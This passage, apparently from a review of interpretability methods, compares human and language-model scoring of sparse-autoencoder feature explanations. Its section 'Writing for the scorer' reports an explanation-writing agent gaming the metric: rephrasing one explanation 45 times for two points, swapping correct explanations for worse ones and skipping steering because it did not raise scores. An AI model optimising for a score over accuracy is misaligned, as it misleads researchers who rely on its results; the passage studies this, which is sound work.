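The average rating of an explanation had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its fuzzing score, 0.60 with its simulation score and 0.59 with its detection score. With only 81 explanations, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.8 for fuzzing and 0.4 to 0.7 for detection, so fuzzing's lead is uncertain. The lead is plausible, though, because the top rating concerns individual tokens, and fuzzing, unlike detection, tests explanations at that level.

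The wording of the top rating also suggests that the raters saw activating contexts with the active tokens marked. If so, they could hardly have noticed that an explanation was too broad. "The word stop" would get a 4 on every context of the invented "stop" feature. The narrower "stop after don't" would get a 4 on the 67.5% of contexts that contain "don't stop" and perhaps a 2 on the rest, which averages 3.35. The raters would prefer the broad explanation, as a detection test with random negatives does. They could still mark down vague explanations, but the correlation of 0.59 is mostly evidence that detection scores and human ratings agree about which explanations fit the activating texts. In the image study by Oikarinen and colleagues, the crowd raters judged both inputs that activated the neuron and inputs that did not.

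### People in the scorer's place

In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method for SAEs, three people did the scorer's job for 30 features of Gemma 2 2B. Each person made 15 predictions per feature, or 450 in total. GPT-5-mini, the study's usual scorer, gave the same answer as the people 97.3% of the time, and the feature scores from the model and the people had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is lower because one changed answer out of 15 moves a feature's score by almost 7 points, which matters when most features have similar scores.

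*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar test with five medical experts and an SAE for a medical search model. The experts used the descriptions of 30 features to judge 15 positive and 15 negative passages. Their averaged answers missed three positives and produced no false positives, with an AUROC of 0.92. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result doesn't show whether low scores are deserved. A perfect result on 15 negatives is also compatible with a specificity of only 0.82.

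Both studies support using a language model in place of a human scorer. Neither tests whether the contexts were well chosen, because a person given the explanation "the word stop" and no counterexamples will make the same mistake as the model.

### Nineteen failures among 50 explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations by hand for the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, hold up on edge cases and weak activations, and have clear limits. If the feature had a clear effect on the model's output, the explanation also had to mention it. Nineteen explanations (38%) failed:

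| Failure | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that miss a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | Input patterns for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words about days and times for a feature that responds to dates in formal event announcements |

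The 38% is not an error rate for detection, because only the nine explanations in the first and third rows clearly describe the wrong set of texts. A long-winded explanation can still deserve a high detection score.

The seven output features pose a separate problem because, to apply an explanation like "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications", a scorer has to guess what the model would predict at each point in the text. This explanation, written by an expert, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of input patterns scored 85.5%. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for such features. They amplify the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the altered text, compared with normal output, raises the probability a second model assigns to the explanation. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on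 this test.

### Expert explanations with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could write test sentences, sample weak activations, steer the model and score its own drafts. They compared it with Delphi and with interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia, prompt tests and steering. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the automatic explanations and scored all three sets. These are the averages for 27 features:

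| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

The experts' explanations scored almost as well as the others on embedding similarity, which ranks contexts by how close they are in meaning to the explanation. They were evidently about the right topics, and fell behind mostly when the scorer had to decide whether a context fit the explanation.

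One feature activates on the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That explanation scored 59%.

The fuller text covers everything the short one covers. If the test had equal numbers of positives and negatives, the short text's score of 97.5% means that the scorer recognised at least 95% of the positives from it. A reader who applied the fuller text literally would also accept all contexts with "so far", and would rarely meet "thus far" or "to date" among random negatives, so the fuller text should have scored about as high. Its score of 59% means that the scorer rejected up to 82% of the positives, accepted up to 82% of the negatives, or did some of both. The scorer may have been too strict, or it may have accepted any context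 with "so" or "to". The counts of misses and false positives would show which.

Parkhamchuk and Payne give a more general account. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. Careful people add qualifications to their explanations to cover the weaker activations, and these qualifications lead the scorer to make mistakes.

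This account only partly fits "so far", because the extra phrases can't matter much if the short text already identifies 95% of the positives. The account also fits poorly with Delphi's average detection score of 85.1%. If the positives came from all strength levels, as in Delphi's example settings, that score requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, so Delphi's simpler explanations must have predicted most of the weak activations too.

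### Were the explanations, the scorer or the features at fault?

The experts' explanations may have been worse at predicting activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better by their own criteria, but those criteria include readability and effects on output. One explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored only 30.5% on detection. Guessing would almost never score that low on a test with 200 contexts, so the scorer must have seen the described pattern more often in the negatives than in the positives. The explanation did well in manual tests, but prompts written to test an idea don't show how much of the feature's activation on ordinary text the explanation accounts for.

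People can write explanations that score well. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, explanations that people wrote for 100 features had a median detection score of 0.74, the same as Llama 70B's. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that people do not always write with detection and fuzzing in mind, and that explanations people find good might need other metrics. The experts' instructions may therefore account for part of the difference between the two studies.

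A weak scorer could also explain the gap of 27 points. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same explanations with different models, the median was 0.70 with Llama 8B, 0.74 with Llama 70B and 0.72 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differences are far too small to account for the gap, although a model that can apply a simple description may still struggle with one that has several conditions. When Haiku judged Delphi and the agent, it also had the advantage of scoring explanations in its own style.

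Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards blaming the features, and call their results weak evidence that many have no clean one-sentence description. They sorted the 27 features by the share of activation that falls on the single most common token. The table shows averages over all three scores:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Best explanation | Experts | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 89.5% |
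| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 76.2% |

Messy features could explain why the best score falls from 92% to 77%, but not why the experts did worse than Delphi, because that gap is largest, at 19.5 points, for the features that are easiest to describe.

Some evidence also suggests that better explanations of difficult features exist. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents refined their explanations by running experiments on new sequences, and predicted the activations of hard-to-interpret features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* also reports that an agent that tests competing hypotheses improved on one-shot explanations.

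The readings make different predictions, so a fairly small experiment could distinguish between them. For each feature, it would compare Delphi's explanation, the expert's, and a short rewrite of the expert's that covers the same texts. People who had not seen the feature, Haiku, and a stronger model from another developer would each apply all three explanations to the same new contexts.

| Cause of the low scores | Expected result |
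|---|---|
| The experts' explanations are inaccurate | All readers do badly with them, and the rewrite does not help |
| The scorer is too weak | The stronger model and the people do well with the original wording |
| The scorer penalises accurate but complicated wording | Haiku does well with the rewrite |
| The features have no clean description | All readers do badly with every version |

The contexts should include weak activations and enough cases of "thus far" and "to date" that the fuller explanation can score higher for covering them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models scored each other's explanations, so neither scored its own. But each set of explanations had only one scorer, so a difference between the sets could come from either model. The experiment should also record the scorer's confidence, as that study did, because a scorer that rejects nearly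 everything may still rank the positives above the negatives.

On the existing evidence, the scorer's trouble with the experts' wording probably explains much of the gap. The "so far" result is hard to explain otherwise, though it comes from a single feature.

### Writing for the scorer

The agent optimised its explanations for the score, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. While working on the feature for nonstandard grammar, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature further. In several other runs it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It rarely used its steering tool, which could have identified output features, because the results did not raise detection or fuzzing scores.

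Parkhamchuk and Payne's own choices had a similar effect. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, which the scorer rated highly. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation scored higher than both Delphi and the full agent. They concluded that every approach they tried had drifted towards "gaming the scoring method".

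Some of the gain from such a search is luck. With a true accuracy of 85% and 200 fresh contexts per test, scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the highest score among 45 equally good explanations would be about 5 points too high. Reusing the same contexts reduces this variation, but the search can then favor explanations that fit those particular contexts. EleutherAI had suggested in 2024 that an explainer could improve its score step by step if it received its earlier explanations, their scores and new examples. New examples make it harder to fit explanations to particular contexts, but random negatives would still do little to lower the scores of broad explanations.

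### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid these problems by leaving out the explanation. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating contexts after seeing other examples, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

In the intruder test, a person or model sees five contexts of 32 tokens and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at strengths within the same tenth of its activation range. The intruder activates some other feature. The active tokens are marked in the four contexts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. A feature's score is the accuracy averaged over the ten strength levels.

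Paulo and Belrose did the detection task themselves, on SAEs for the small model SmolLM2 135M. In the extended version published in 2026, which covers 105 features, they report a human accuracy of 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

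The 2025 version compares human intruder scores with other measures on 56 features:

| Measure | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder test by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 |
| Similarity between example contexts, from a small embedding model | 0.48 |

The high first value is unsurprising, since the person and the model do the same task. Detection also depends on the explanation, so a feature with an obvious pattern can get a low score if the explainer misses it. Fuzzing and the intruder test both use marked tokens, which may again explain fuzzing's lead over detection. A feature with high intruder accuracy and a low detection score probably needs a better explanation or scorer. Running the intruder test on the 27 features of Parkhamchuk and Payne would therefore be a good way to check whether they lack a recognisable pattern.

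Accuracy was up to 20 points lower at the lower strength levels but still clearly above chance, so the weak activations were not pure noise. However, testing one level at a time could hide a change in meaning between levels. The "buffer" feature might score well on strong contexts about buffers and on weak ones about *Buffy*. Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes by taking the intruder from another strength level of the same feature. Llama 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was a weak context among four of the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when it was a strong context among four weak ones.

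The difficulty of the test still depends on where the intruder comes from. A context that activates an arbitrary other feature is usually about something else, so it is as easy to reject as a random negative. For example, if the other four contexts contain "don't stop", an intruder about bus stops could show whether the feature responds to "stop" in general, but an intruder about tax law can't.

The marks could also give the intruder away. It has the average number of marks for the activating contexts, rounded down, but they are on randomly chosen tokens, which are more scattered than a marked phrase. Chen removed a similar clue from fuzzing by giving the negatives the mark positions of real positives. The rule that only counted marks then scored at chance, while the score from Llama 70B hardly changed.

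The average also depends on which features the tester samples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. An early comparison happened to use features that activate very often, and almost none had a clear pattern. The study then sampled 150 features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency. Of the 141 that passed screening, 61 scored significantly above chance.
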